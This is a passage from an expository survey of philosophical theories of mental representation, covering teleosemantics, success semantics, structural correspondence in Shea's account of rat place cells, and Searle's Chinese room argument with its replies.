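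Papineau's reply is less severe. He allows that Swampman would have beliefs in the everyday sense, but holds that teleosemantics is about what representation consists of in the actual world, where every creature with beliefs has a history of selection. He admits that his theory would be false if a Swampman actually existed. Schulte objects that anyone who claims to reduce representation to selection cannot allow that one could exist without the other. His objection seems right if the reduction is like those in chemistry, as Papineau suggests. Many philosophers hold that if water is H₂O, nothing made of anything else could be water.

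Other philosophers explain content by functions that don't depend on history. For Bence Nanay, a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever would now contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's states could have content from the start. According to the encyclopedia, Nanay's account of functions has been heavily criticized. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to goals such as survival, but what counts as regular depends on a population that may extend into the past, so his theory does not entirely avoid history. Defenders of these theories also have to explain how a part that does not work can still have a function, which the historical account explains easily.

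Papineau doubts that anything is gained by leaving history out. Every actual watch had a maker, and to understand how one works we have to ask what its parts are for, even if someone could insist that anything portable that keeps time is a watch, whether or not anybody made it for that purpose. This analogy shows why biologists study history, but not that an organism's present states get their content from it. *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics* (Rama, 2024) examines whether theories like Papineau's mistakenly use evolution to explain what goes on in an organism now.

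The difficulty is smaller for theories on which learning can give brain states functions. If Swampman burns his hand on a stove and learns to avoid stoves, Dretske can say that a state of Swampman's brain has acquired a function. Swampman would then start to represent things soon after leaving the swamp.

### From flies to quarks

According to the encyclopedia, the most serious objection to teleosemantics is the difficulty of explaining sophisticated concepts, such as those of quarks or future events. Frogs could benefit from detecting flies because flies are in some places and not in others. Quarks are everywhere, so our ancestors could not have gained an advantage by detecting where they were. Tomorrow's events could not have caused anyone's ancestors to survive either. The encyclopedia adds that no naturalistic theory has yet made clear how people think about democracy, quarks or even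 carburettors.

A new thought made from old concepts gets its function from the system that combines them, as a new bee dance gets its function from the system of dances. Papineau's example is "old tables make good toothpicks", which he doubts anybody had thought before he wrote it. Combination does not explain how the concepts TABLE and TOOTHPICK get their own functions, since no genes were selected for them. Papineau suggests that learning can select among a person's ways of responding by keeping those that work, and that selection can also act on ways of thinking that children pick up from their parents.

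Millikan relies on derived functions. Suppose people have inherited a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. It helped our ancestors by enabling them to recognise whichever people they met. When it enables a child to recognise her aunt, the child's new concept has the derived function of recognising that woman, whom no ancestor saw. A similar mechanism for animals could explain how BESS refers to one horse. This is an important advantage over Fodor's theory, which did not cover symbols for individuals.

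QUARK is harder because physicists can't recognise quarks by looking at them and instead learn about them from instruments, calculations and one another. A Millikanian could suppose that people have inherited a more general ability to form concepts of whatever produces the evidence they collect, and that QUARK has the derived function of keeping track of quarks. But the Millikanian would have to describe the function of this ability without using words like "concept" and "evidence", which already involve content. They would also have to explain why QUARK is about quarks and not about the readings on the instruments, which is the same problem that Dretske's bacteria raised.

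Chemists presumably formed the concept PHLOGISTON with the same ability. But phlogiston does not exist, so the concept's derived function cannot have been to keep track of it in the way that the child's concept keeps track of her aunt. Perhaps PHLOGISTON combined simpler concepts, such as SUBSTANCE and BURNING. If so, derived functions alone do not explain its content, and the theory also needs an account of how concepts combine.

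## Truth as what makes actions succeed: success semantics, 1990 to 2013

Like Papineau, J. T. Whyte explained the content of beliefs by the success of the actions they cause, but he did not rely on past selection to explain desires. His 1990 article "Success Semantics" turned Ramsey's remark about the chicken into a principle about every belief. The principle, which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*, is that a belief's truth condition is whatever would ensure that a person who acts on the belief gets what she wants, whichever desire she is acting on.

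Suppose a woman opens the fridge because she wants a beer and believes that there is beer in it. She gets what she wants if the fridge contains beer, but not if it contains only lemonade. If she had just wanted a cold drink, she would also have opened the fridge, and lemonade would have been good enough. We can't tell from that desire alone whether she believes that the fridge contains beer or only that it contains a cold drink. But Whyte's condition has to guarantee success for any desire, and of these two candidates, only the presence of beer guarantees it for both of hers.

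Two bottles of beer in the fridge would also guarantee success both times, but she need not believe that there are two. Ramsey avoided this problem by making the condition necessary as well as sufficient. Whyte's principle needs a similar restriction, so that a belief's truth condition includes only the minimum that guarantees success.

The principle deals well with the disjunction problem. Take the woman whose symbol HORSE fires for 50 horses and for ten cows she meets at night. Suppose she fetches a saddle whenever HORSE fires and she wants to ride. She gets her ride from the horses but not from the cows. The condition "horse or cow at night" fits all 60 firings but does not guarantee her a ride. Neither does "horsey look", since the cows look horsey in the dark.

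### Other beliefs and hidden obstacles

If the woman who wants a beer wrongly believes that the fridge is in the cellar, she will not get one, even though she is right about what is in the fridge. Simon Blackburn made this objection in 2005, writing that there may be "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head". The usual reply is to compare several actions that involve the same belief:

| She wants | So she | She succeeds if |
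|---|---|---|
| to drink a beer | takes a bottle and looks for the opener in the drawer | there is beer in the fridge and an opener in the drawer |
| to tell a guest where the beer is | says "In the fridge" | there is beer in the fridge and the guest understands English |
| to make room for a cake | moves the beer to the balcony | there is beer in the fridge and the cake fits in its place |

All the actions based on a person's belief about the beer share only one condition for success, which is that there is beer in the fridge. Nanay compares finding truth conditions this way to solving simultaneous equations, in which each action provides one equation and the beliefs are the unknowns. Her belief about the opener gets its truth condition in the same way, from other things she would do with an opener.

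Robert Brandom pointed out in 1994 that an action can fail even if all the beliefs behind it are true. Someone may have padlocked the fridge, and the woman may have no beliefs about padlocks. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, so the woman does have a false belief.

Nanay argues that this reply fails however one defines the extra belief. If it is the belief people need to be motivated to act, they only have to believe that they have some chance of success, and being right about that does not guarantee success. If it is whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition. Brandom had already objected that this would hold whatever the other beliefs were about.

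*Ramsey's Principle Re-situated* (Dokic and Engel 2005) defends the principle by comparing action with knowledge. Someone who knows by looking that it is raining is in a position to know that she is not dreaming, even if she has not considered it. Similarly, someone who succeeds in getting a beer is in a position to know that there was no padlock on the fridge. Dokic and Engel count her as implicitly believing that there was no padlock, so the principle does not require people to think of every possible obstacle.

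In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) replies that she has this implicit belief only when she succeeds. If a padlock stops her, nothing in her experience justifies believing that there is no padlock. But Whyte's principle requires her to have a false belief in that case, so Dokic and Engel's defence does not work.

González de Prado Salas thinks Nanay and Brandom were too quick to call the principle empty, since one can still compare actions. He objects instead that the comparison may never isolate a single condition. A cook who believes that the water is boiling can put pasta in it or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta spoils only the first plan and very salty water only the second, so neither affects the content of the belief. But very low air pressure would spoil both, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature.

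Some further action might separate boiling from air pressure, but a person is disposed to do only so many things, and an animal far fewer. Someone in the eleventh century could have beliefs about chairs without being disposed to do anything with a chair in the absence of gravity. On Whyte's principle, it is hard to say why those beliefs are not partly about gravity.

A defender of success semantics could borrow Millikan's answer about beavers and oxygen. The cook's belief varies with whether the water is boiling and not with the air pressure, which is a reason to leave air pressure out of the belief's content. But this answer explains content partly by what the belief varies with, rather than by success alone.

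### What a desire is for

The beer example assumed that the woman wants beer. Whyte also held that a desire's fulfilment condition is whatever the person's actions would bring about if her beliefs were true. With only these two principles, the theory would be circular. They would fit the woman's opening the fridge just as well if we said that she wants lemonade and believes that there is lemonade in the fridge.

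Whyte tried to break the circle in a 1991 article. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out his solution in three steps:

1. A basic desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and also makes the person more likely to act in the same way the next time she has it. Sour milk may put an end to hunger, but it does not encourage anyone to drink it again.
2. The contents of basic desires determine the truth conditions of the beliefs that combine with them.
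3. Those beliefs determine what the remaining desires are for. A wish to be cremated is one of these, since nobody is around afterwards to have the wish go away.

Whyte saw a problem with the first step. If someone wants real cherries but cannot tell them from good imitations, the imitations will end her desire and encourage her to buy more. He therefore added that these effects must persist however much her perception improves. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that what counts as an improvement depends on what the person wants, which makes the account circular again.

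Chandler's objection concerns the other two steps. To find a belief's truth condition, Whyte needs to know what would fulfil every desire that the belief could combine with. A belief that combines only with basic desires cannot help explain any other desires, and if it also combines with others, Whyte must already know their contents. Chandler is right that the steps cannot be taken in order. Whyte could instead hold the contents of the basic desires fixed and look for an assignment of contents to all the other desires and the beliefs that satisfies his principles together. But he would have to show that only one assignment does so.

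Chandler also mentions in a footnote that true beliefs can guarantee outcomes the agent doesn't want. When the woman takes a beer from the fridge, she is guaranteed to leave one fewer bottle in it, but she may not want that.

Papineau avoids the circle by using selection to determine what desires are for, so he faces the problems of Swampman and of desires that selection could not have favoured. *Success Semantics: Motivations, Problems, and Solutions*, a later University of Alberta thesis, starts from "immediate desires", whose content does not depend on the agent's other mental states. An urge to be rid of an itch seems a good candidate, because it stops when the itch does, whatever the person believes. The thesis then explains other desires by the outcomes that actions would make more probable if the agent's beliefs were true.

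This is a better starting point than a desire for cherries, because an itch has no convincing imitation. But beliefs explained by such urges are at first only about what relieves itches or tastes like a cherry. Explaining a belief that distinguishes real cherries from perfect imitations takes further steps, none of which can assume the content it is meant to explain.

### Lucky successes and idle beliefs

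False beliefs can also lead to success. In an example from González de Prado Salas, someone believes that the four o'clock train to London leaves at five, but her watch is an hour fast, so she catches it. Whyte claimed only that true beliefs guarantee success, so the example doesn't contradict him, but it does show that one success is poor evidence of what a belief is about. Whyte replies, as do Dokic and Engel, that the actions a belief could lead to will all succeed only if the belief is true. For example, if the traveller tells a friend with an accurate watch that the train leaves at five, the friend will miss it.

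The reply requires some action in which the errors do not cancel out. If everyone's watch ran an hour fast and everyone read the timetable an hour late, nobody would miss a train, but it would be more natural to say that "five o'clock" meant four o'clock to them.

Many beliefs never lead to any action. Someone may believe, for example, that Julius Caesar had an odd number of hairs on the day he died. Whyte's principle concerns what a belief would cause if the person had a suitable desire, and she could bet on the number being odd. But whether she would win depends on what the words of the bet mean, and those words get their meaning at least partly from the thoughts of the people who use them.

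### Blackburn and the names

Blackburn's version of success semantics can deal with this belief because it starts with the parts of beliefs. The symbols for Caesar, hairs and odd numbers also occur in beliefs that people act on, for example when someone with an odd number of socks looks for the missing one. On his account, a name "a" refers to a thing a if actions based on beliefs containing "a" are "typically successful, when they are, at least partly because of something about a".

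Suppose a woman believes that the beer is in the fridge, that the fridge is leaking and that the fridge is too wide for the lift. So she looks in it for beer, puts a towel under it and has it carried up the stairs. If these actions succeed, they do so partly because of the fridge's contents, its leak and its width. Her mental symbol FRIDGE refers to the fridge because each success depends partly on it.

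Blackburn addresses what makes a name stand for its object, a question Ramsey set aside in 1927. His rule applies to particular things, which Fodor's laws did not cover. For example, the symbol BESS refers to one brown mare if its user's successes in feeding, riding and selling her depend on facts about that mare.

The same approach might explain why the first place in a relation is for one thing and the second for another. Someone who thinks KNIFE LEFT-OF BOOK and wants the knife reaches to the left of the book. If she thinks BOOK LEFT-OF KNIFE, she reaches to the right. Her reaching succeeds in both cases if the first name names the thing on the left. Ramsey's account of word order lacked this sort of fact about use. Blackburn would need to add a similar rule for relations to his rule for names.

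Blackburn claims that when an action succeeds, and not by accident, it succeeds because the world is as the person represents it. The padlocked fridge is less of a problem for him, because he does not claim that true beliefs guarantee success. González de Prado Salas doubts that one can tell which successes are accidental without already knowing what the person's symbols mean.

He also thinks shared conditions are still a problem. Everything a bird does with its symbol for flying insects may depend on certain atmospheric conditions as well as on the insects, so the symbol might refer to those conditions too. Blackburn suggests ignoring general background conditions, such as oxygen and gravity, on which all success depends. But if the bird also catches worms under water, where the atmosphere doesn't matter, then the atmospheric conditions are not part of that general background. An engineer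 studying flight would mention them when explaining how the bird caught an insect, though a birdwatcher might not.

González de Prado Salas does not claim that these arguments are decisive. They are strongest for animals that use a symbol in only a few ways. People do so many different things with fridges that it is hard to think of anything else that matters every time, apart from background conditions that matter for everything they do.

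### Nanay's simpler states

Nanay accepts the objections to success semantics as a theory of belief. Like Ramsey himself, he keeps Ramsey's formula from the chicken example for simpler states. Nanay applies it to what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, for example, a person has to represent its position to know where to reach, its size to know how wide to open her hand, and its weight to know how hard to lift.

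Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. Someone who puts on goggles that shift everything to the left will at first throw a basketball to the left of the basket. After some practice she throws accurately, and when she takes the goggles off she misses again until she readjusts. He says that during this readjustment she sees the basket in the same place and has the same beliefs about where it is, so something else must have changed.

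On Nanay's account, a correct pragmatic representation does not guarantee success but makes it more likely:

P(success, given that the representation is correct) > P(success, given that it is incorrect).

This must hold whatever else is going on in the person's mind, which answers Blackburn's objection about rubbish in the head. The apple may still explode when she touches it, but she is more likely to pick it up if she represents its position correctly. The content of such a state is quite limited. Cary Grant and Archibald Leach are the same man, so slapping one takes the same movement as slapping the other, and Nanay therefore holds that the pragmatic representation is the same too. It represents where the man's face is and not who he is.

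González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions make success more likely. His example is a frog that represents a target in one place and shoots its tongue there. To add numbers, suppose a fly is equally likely to be in any of 20 positions in a row, and the frog aims at position 12. Its tongue lands there 80 per cent of the time, but the wind pushes it to position 11 in 10 per cent of cases and to position 13 in another 10 per cent.

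| Condition | Chance of a catch if it holds | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| the fly is at position 12 | 0.80 | about 0.01 |
| the fly is at position 13 | 0.10 | about 0.05 |
| the fly is somewhere from 11 to 20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| the fly is at position 12 and no wind deflects the tongue | 1 | about 0.01 |

All four conditions meet Nanay's requirement, though the frog represents only the first. If we chose the condition that makes success most likely, we would pick the fourth, but there is no reason to think that the frog represents the wind. Nanay could say that the first condition makes success most likely in normal circumstances, but he would then have to explain which circumstances are normal. If he could do that, he could leave out probability and say that true representations guarantee success in those circumstances.

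### How much success can explain

Success semantics does not yet fully reduce content. It needs an independent account of at least some desires and a reason to pick out one condition from all those on which success depends. Facts about selection or about what a state varies with may provide both, but then content depends on those facts as well as on success.

The success of actions may be enough to explain what makes a few mental states correct. González de Prado Salas allows that if someone sees a glass as something she can drink from, her perception is correct if and only if drinking from it would succeed. He suggests that some animals' representations may all be of this kind. But success does not explain what makes a belief that the glass contains water true, since the belief could be true even if she couldn't drink because someone had glued the glass to the table.

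For ordinary beliefs, success is more useful as a constraint. Any account of what HORSE means should help explain why the woman gets her ride from horses and not cows, and saying that it means "horse or cow at night" does not. The constraint leaves open how a belief produces success. Ramsey compared belief to a map. A traveller who follows a map arrives because the places on it are arranged like the places on the ground, and Whyte's principle does not mention this likeness.

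## Structural likeness and its use: from Newman's objection to Shea, 1928 to 2018

A traveller can use a railway map that doesn't look like the railway, as long as the stations are in the same order on the map as on the line. Philosophers call this kind of likeness structural correspondence.

Suppose three cells in an animal's brain, p, q and r, fire in that order, and three towns, Aston, Barford and Colby, lie in that order from west to east along a road. Let f pair p with Aston, q with Barford and r with Colby. Write R for "fires before" and S for "is west of". The cells and the towns correspond in structure if, for any two cells x and y,

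x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y).

The condition holds here. For example, cell p fires before cell q, and Aston is west of Barford. Cell r does not fire before q, and Colby is not west of Barford. The two relations have the same pattern, even though firing before something is nothing like lying west of it.

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that we learn almost nothing from structure alone. His result is a problem for the view that the cells represent the towns because of the correspondence between them. On that view, the order of firing stands for the order of the towns without any separate symbol for "west of", just as Ramsey needed no separate name for loving.

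### Newman's proof

Newman was replying to Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world. We can illustrate Newman's proof with any three things, say a teapot, the Moon and the number seven. The mapping g pairs p with the teapot, q with the Moon and r with seven. We define a relation T by a list: the teapot has T to the Moon, the Moon has T to seven, the teapot has T to seven, and no other pair has it. Then x fires before y if and only if g(x) has T to g(y), because the list copies the firing order. The proof uses no fact about the three things except that there are three of them.

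Two things would not be enough, because two of the cells, say p and q, would have to share a partner. That partner would have to stand in T to itself, since p fires before q, and also not stand in T to itself, since p does not fire before p. So the structure fixes only the number of things. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cites Newman's paper as an early statement of a worry that now faces every theory of this kind. If structure alone determined content, no arrangement of the cells could be wrong. There are six ways to pair the three cells with the three towns, and for each there is a relation that makes the correspondence exact. Suppose Barford has the most people and Colby the fewest:

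| p, q and r go with | "Fires before" then corresponds to |
|---|---|
| Aston, Barford, Colby | is west of |
| Colby, Barford, Aston | is east of |
| Barford, Aston, Colby | has more people than |
| Colby, Aston, Barford | has fewer people than |
| Aston, Colby, Barford | only a list of pairs |
| Barford, Colby, Aston | only a list of pairs |

In a larger example from Shea, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London corresponded to the settlements, rivers and mountains of India before the Survey of India mapped them. But nobody could have used the pebbles to find their way to Delhi.

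### Putnam's permutation and Lewis's reply

Field's rules determine whether a sentence is true from what its parts refer to. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that the truth of sentences does not determine what their parts refer to.

Suppose a thinker has the inner symbols ASTON, BARFORD, COLBY and WEST-OF. We can reinterpret them by swapping two towns, so that ASTON refers to Colby and COLBY refers to Aston. To compensate, we take WEST-OF to stand for the relation we call "is east of". ASTON WEST-OF BARFORD is still true, but now because Colby is east of Barford rather than because Aston is west of Barford. BARFORD WEST-OF ASTON is still false. Putnam's argument covers every sentence in a language and any reshuffling of objects, as long as we adjust the relations to match. So a theory like Whyte's, which gives truth conditions to whole beliefs, does not yet settle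 what their parts stand for.

One reply is that ASTON refers to Aston because Aston, and not Colby, has the right causal connection with it. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret the word "causes" too. David Lewis objected that a causal theorist claims the causes themselves have to connect the symbol with the town, not that a sentence about causes has to come out true on some interpretation.

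Lewis also proposed, in papers of 1983 and 1984, that some properties and relations are more natural than others and that reference favours the natural ones. "West of" is a better candidate than a relation defined by a list. This rules out the last two rows of the table, along with the teapot. But "east of" is as natural as "west of", and naturalness doesn't determine whether the cells represent the towns' positions or their populations. Shea thinks that requiring natural relations on both sides would exclude too much, and that a theory should in any case give a reason for excluding some relations and not others.

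### Putting a correspondence to use

Robert Cummins's 1996 example of a driverless car suggests such a reason. The car carries a card with a slit cut along its length, and a pin in the slit steers the front wheels. As the car moves, cogs on the rear axle pull the card along, and where the slit lies to the right of centre, the pin turns the wheels right. If the bends in the slit match the bends in the track, the car gets through without touching the sides, although it cannot detect them.

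Many relations hold among the points on the card and among the parts of the track, but only the spatial relations on the card affect the steering, and the car's success depends on where the track bends. The car's use of the card therefore rules out Newman's lists for both the card and the track. It also explains why the card represents the track and not the other way round, which likeness alone could not explain.

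Philosophers have given use different roles. Cummins held that the slit represents any track with the right shape, and that use determines only its target, the particular track to which the car is applying it. An error occurs when the target doesn't have the shape the slit represents. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie (2004) counted only physical relations among the vehicles towards structural likeness, and added that the system must interpret the vehicles by adjusting its behaviour to what they represent. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) required the system's success to depend causally on the structural correspondence. One could test for this dependence in the car by bending the slit a little further on each run and counting the collisions.

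### William Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey asked what a state must do inside a system to count as a representation and not merely a cause. He called this the job description challenge.

William Ramsey compared simple detectors to the firing pin of a rifle. When someone pulls the trigger, the pin shoots forward and the charge explodes. Saying that the pin represents that a finger has moved and tells the cartridge to fire adds nothing to this mechanical explanation. Ramsey thought the same was true of a cell that fires when a certain thing is present and so triggers a response, since the cell passes on an effect as the pin does. Dretske's magnetic bacteria illustrate this well because, as Shea notes, they line up with a magnetic field even when dead.

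The card in Cummins's car is a map that stands in for the track. We can't explain how the car turns correctly without mentioning that a bend in the card's slit matches a bend in the track. A car with rods on its bumpers could follow the same track by steering away from whatever pushed a rod in. The rods would cause the steering, but nothing inside the car would stand in for the track.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes William Ramsey's later complaint that researchers call almost any causal step in a neural network a representation. Ramsey wrote that the representational theory of mind was "slowly becoming the 'causally relevant to the processing theory of mind'".

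Alex Morgan objected in 2014 that detectors have structure too. The possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer mirror the possible temperatures, so if correspondence makes a map a representation, the thermometer should count as one too. Shea's discussion of the bee dance suggests an answer. Different dances correspond systematically to different directions, as Millikan emphasised, but the bees that follow a dance use its correlation with the nectar and don't compare it with other dances. The car, by contrast, uses the relation between two positions on its card during a single journey. Shea adds that if the car constantly detected where it was on the track, it would no longer be using that relation, even with the same card inside it.

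Shea does not conclude that the dance lacks content. Unlike William Ramsey, he thinks that a correlation can also make a state a representation if the system uses it in the right way.

### Shea's theory

Shea's 2018 theory builds on the selected functions of Millikan and Papineau. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a theory based on functions can appeal to a correspondence that a cognitive system is supposed to exploit. Shea begins with the tasks that a system performs. An outcome is one of its tasks if it meets two conditions:

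1. The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to different inputs and in different outside conditions.
2. Past outcomes of this kind help to explain why the system still produces them, because natural selection favoured them, the individual learned from feedback, or they helped the individual organism to persist.

A ball that shakes until it rolls to the bottom of a crater fails the first condition, since it does not adjust to anything. The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight until it detects more of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. The bacterium has survived partly because this behaviour took it away from harm, whatever happened to its ancestors. Learning can also create tasks that do an animal no good, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates its own brain's reward centres. Shea allows that a designer can give a machine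 a task, but he sets such cases aside when explaining original content, because they depend on what the designer intended.

His use of history is less demanding than Millikan's. Suppose an earthquake in a workshop assembles a device that runs along a bench and always stops at the same place. If someone knocks it and it starts stopping somewhere else, there is no reason yet to call this a failure. But if the first place has a power source and the device has already recharged there, reaching that place has helped to keep it going, so stopping elsewhere is now a failure. Swampman would acquire tasks in the same way.

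Shea then asks how the system performs its tasks. An inner state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains the system's success. For structural correspondence, he requires that:

1. the system's processing is sensitive to the relation R among its inner states;
2. the outside things, and the relation S among them, matter to the system's tasks;
3. the correspondence between R and S directly explains how the system performs those tasks, because the inner states carry out a procedure that relies on it.

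When these conditions hold, x's bearing R to y represents that f(x) bears S to f(y). R must affect the system's processing and S must affect its success, so Shea does not need to require that R and S both be natural relations.

The theory also gives a reason to call some detectors representations. A rat recognises a place from different angles and reaches it by different movements, so a list of its sensations and muscle movements would leave out what its successes have in common. The rifle's firing pin responds to one kind of push and has one kind of effect, so Shea agrees with William Ramsey that calling it a representation would explain nothing further.

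### Place cells

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. Some of its cells, called place cells, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. One may fire in the top right corner of a square arena, and another halfway down the left side. A rat could learn to press a lever in one corner by relying only on the cell for that corner, without a map.

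As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another, though the cells are not arranged in the brain like the places in the arena. When the rat is resting or about to move, the cells also fire in sequences that are not responses to its current surroundings. Some of these sequences match routes that the rat is about to take to places where it has found food. Researchers have proposed several models of how the brain finds the shortest route. For simplicity, Shea supposes that the brain runs through several sequences and picks the shortest.

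Suppose a rat is at A and has found food at D. It can get there through B, or through C and E. Neighbouring places are 20 cm apart.

| Sequence of cells | Steps | Length of the route |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 2 | 40 cm |
| A, C, E, D | 3 | 60 cm |

The rat picks the two-step sequence and takes the 40 cm route. Getting to the food is one of its tasks, because it has been rewarded with food for going there before and can get there from different starting points. Each cell represents a place because the rat uses the cell's correlation with that place. A link between two cells represents that their places are near each other, because the rat uses the correspondence between links and nearness to choose its route.

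Now suppose a fault lets the cell for A activate the cell for E directly. The sequence A, E, D then has only two steps, so the rat can no longer tell that the route through B is shorter. If it sets off for E, it will run 60 cm. The link between these cells misrepresents A and E as neighbours, which explains the rat's mistake.

Newman's proof still applies to the cells, because we could pair them with five coins in a drawer and define a relation among the coins that copies the links between the cells exactly. But moving the coins would not change how quickly the rat reached its food, whereas moving the food or blocking the way through B would. The links also need not represent whatever they match most closely. Shea imagines a case in which they mirror differences in light more accurately than distances. They would still represent distances, because light could help explain the rat's route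 only through its correlation with where things are.

This comes close to what Ramsey wanted in 1927. The cells are like names, and a relation between them stands for a relation between the things they name. Use explains both what the cells stand for and what the relation between them stands for. But if A is near B, then B is near A, so the example does not show how a brain represents a relation in which order matters.

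Shea's nearest example of that is an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues. People moved among six boxes by pressing left or right, and won or lost money at each step. In box 1, pressing right earned 20 pence and led to box 4. People planned several steps ahead, but tended to ignore routes that began with a loss of 70 pence, even when such a route was best overall. Shea supposes that the brain state for box 1 leads to the state for box 4, and that the order of the states represents which box leads to which. This would distinguish "1 leads to 4" from "4 leads to 1". He offers this only as a possibility, because the neural details are not known.

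Shea does not claim to explain beliefs, desires or conscious states. He also leaves aside sentences, for which it is harder to say what the relation between subject and predicate corresponds to. If that relation corresponds to a further relation of "having" between a thing and a property, something must connect "having" to the thing and the property, and this may lead to a regress.

Yetman objects that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will consistently fail to find their way, but it is still a map of Toronto. This is true, but the map's content comes from the people who made it. An inner map has no maker, and if no animal had ever succeeded by using it, it would be hard to say why it was a map of one place rather than another. Shea can also allow that an animal's inner map keeps its content when the animal fails consistently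 after an injury, because earlier successes have already fixed that content.

### Is content only a gloss?

Frances Egan accepts much of Shea's description of what happens in a brain but denies that content is part of the explanation. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) calls content a heuristic gloss, a convenient way for theorists to summarise how inner states correlate with things outside.

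Her first argument concerns Shea's word "directly". He says that the signal in a frog's brain represents a nutritious flying object. The signal's correlation with small dark things also helps to explain how the frog gets food, but only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious. Egan replies that flies, small dark things and nutritious flying objects all cause the signal, and that the frog exploits all three correlations equally. She thinks that choosing the correlation that gives the simplest explanation reflects theorists' preferences, so it cannot determine content in a naturalistic theory. Shea had already answered in his book that explanations depend on objective relations between things, not on anyone's preferences. Egan agrees that the relations are objective, but says there are too many of them.

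Egan also argues that Shea could leave content out. We can explain why the faulty rat took the long route by saying that its brain linked two cells in a way that usually correlates with places being close together, although the corresponding places were far apart. She thinks that saying the link misrepresented the places adds nothing essential to this explanation. Shea replies that anyone who accepts the explanation has accepted everything he means by content and objects only to the word. Egan denies that the dispute is verbal.

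Bechtel (2016) had already defended the opposite view about research on place cells. He argued that descriptions of neural activity as representation "are not mere glosses", because neuroscientists set out to identify representations and find out how the brain constructs and uses them. This is good evidence of what neuroscientists believe they are doing. Egan could reply that they would run the same experiments even if they were looking only for useful correlations.

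A better reply is that theorists' preferences do not decide which outside facts the rat depends on. Blocking the way through B changes how well the rat does, while rearranging coins in a drawer does not. Egan can accept this, but it limits her first argument. The remaining choice is between close competitors, such as the distance between two places and the time it takes to run between them. Shea accepts that several correspondences may explain the rat's success equally well, and that the content is then indeterminate to the same degree.

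## Can symbols or text alone refer? From Searle to the debate on language models, 1980 to 2026

A rat's place cells help it reach food, so Shea can explain what they represent by what they help the rat do. A use that connects symbols with the world is harder to find in a program that only takes in symbols and gives out other symbols. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), John Searle argued that running such a program is never enough to understand anything.

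Searle was responding to software that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burnt one and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a good program answers that he did not, even though that isn't stated in the story. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He chooses which characters to pass back by following the rulebook, which identifies characters only by their shapes. His answers could be as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he would not know that the story was about a hamburger. A computer programmed with the same rules would do only what he does, so Searle concluded that it would not understand the story either.

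He later set out the argument with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols according to their shapes (syntax).
2. Minds have contents (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.

So running a program is not enough for having a mind. The most common reply is that Searle is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese.

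The Chinese room is supposed to make the third premise obvious, but Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that it is an empirical claim and could be false. Paul and Patricia Churchland made a similar point in 1990 with a story about a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. This produces electromagnetic waves but no visible light, so he might conclude that light cannot consist of such waves. He would be wrong, because the magnet's waves oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see.

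Most of the theories described so far can accept the third premise, since they explain content by causes, selection or successful use. But a computer running a program also has causes, a history and surroundings, so the premise shows at most that the program alone does not give the computer's states content.

### Robots and vending machines

According to the robot reply, the symbols would have content if the computer controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answered by imagining his room inside the robot's head. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He added that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, because they rely on connections with the world as well as on the program.

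Fodor replied in the same year that the example shows only that a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and things. A naturalist can also question whether the man's knowledge matters, since a place cell can represent a rat's location without knowing where the rat is. If a certain character regularly led the robot to hamburgers, and the robot kept using it for that reason, Shea's theory could count the character as representing hamburgers even though the man inside did not know what it meant.

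Searle thought that a machine has only the content that people give it, while human minds have content of their own. In a 1987 essay, Daniel Dennett argued that not even human minds have content of their own in this sense. His example was a vending machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts an American quarter. If a metal slug of the right size causes Q, the machine has made a mistake. If someone then moves the machine to Panama because it also accepts the quarter-balboa, a local coin, the machine makes no mistake when a quarter-balboa causes Q. Its mechanism is the same, but people have chosen it for a different job.

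Most people would say that Q has derived content. Dennett then asked readers to imagine that they want to sleep for several centuries in a capsule and must build a robot to protect it. The robot will have to find energy, avoid dangers and make plans that its builder cannot foresee, but it exists to serve the builder's purposes. If this makes the robot's content derived, Dennett argued, so is ours, because natural selection designed us to preserve our genes.

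Dennett's comparison makes it hard to deny that a machine has original content just because somebody designed it. But it does not show that human content is derived in the way a road sign's is. Natural selection has no thoughts, unlike the people who make signs, so if it gave a frog's states their content, that content did not come from any earlier content. In principle, training could give a network's states content in the same way.

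### Content and consciousness

Searle, by contrast, argued in 1990 that a state can have original content only if it is conscious or could become conscious. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, though they are the same substance. Searle thought that the way water seems to her could settle which she wants, but that facts about neurons and behaviour never could.

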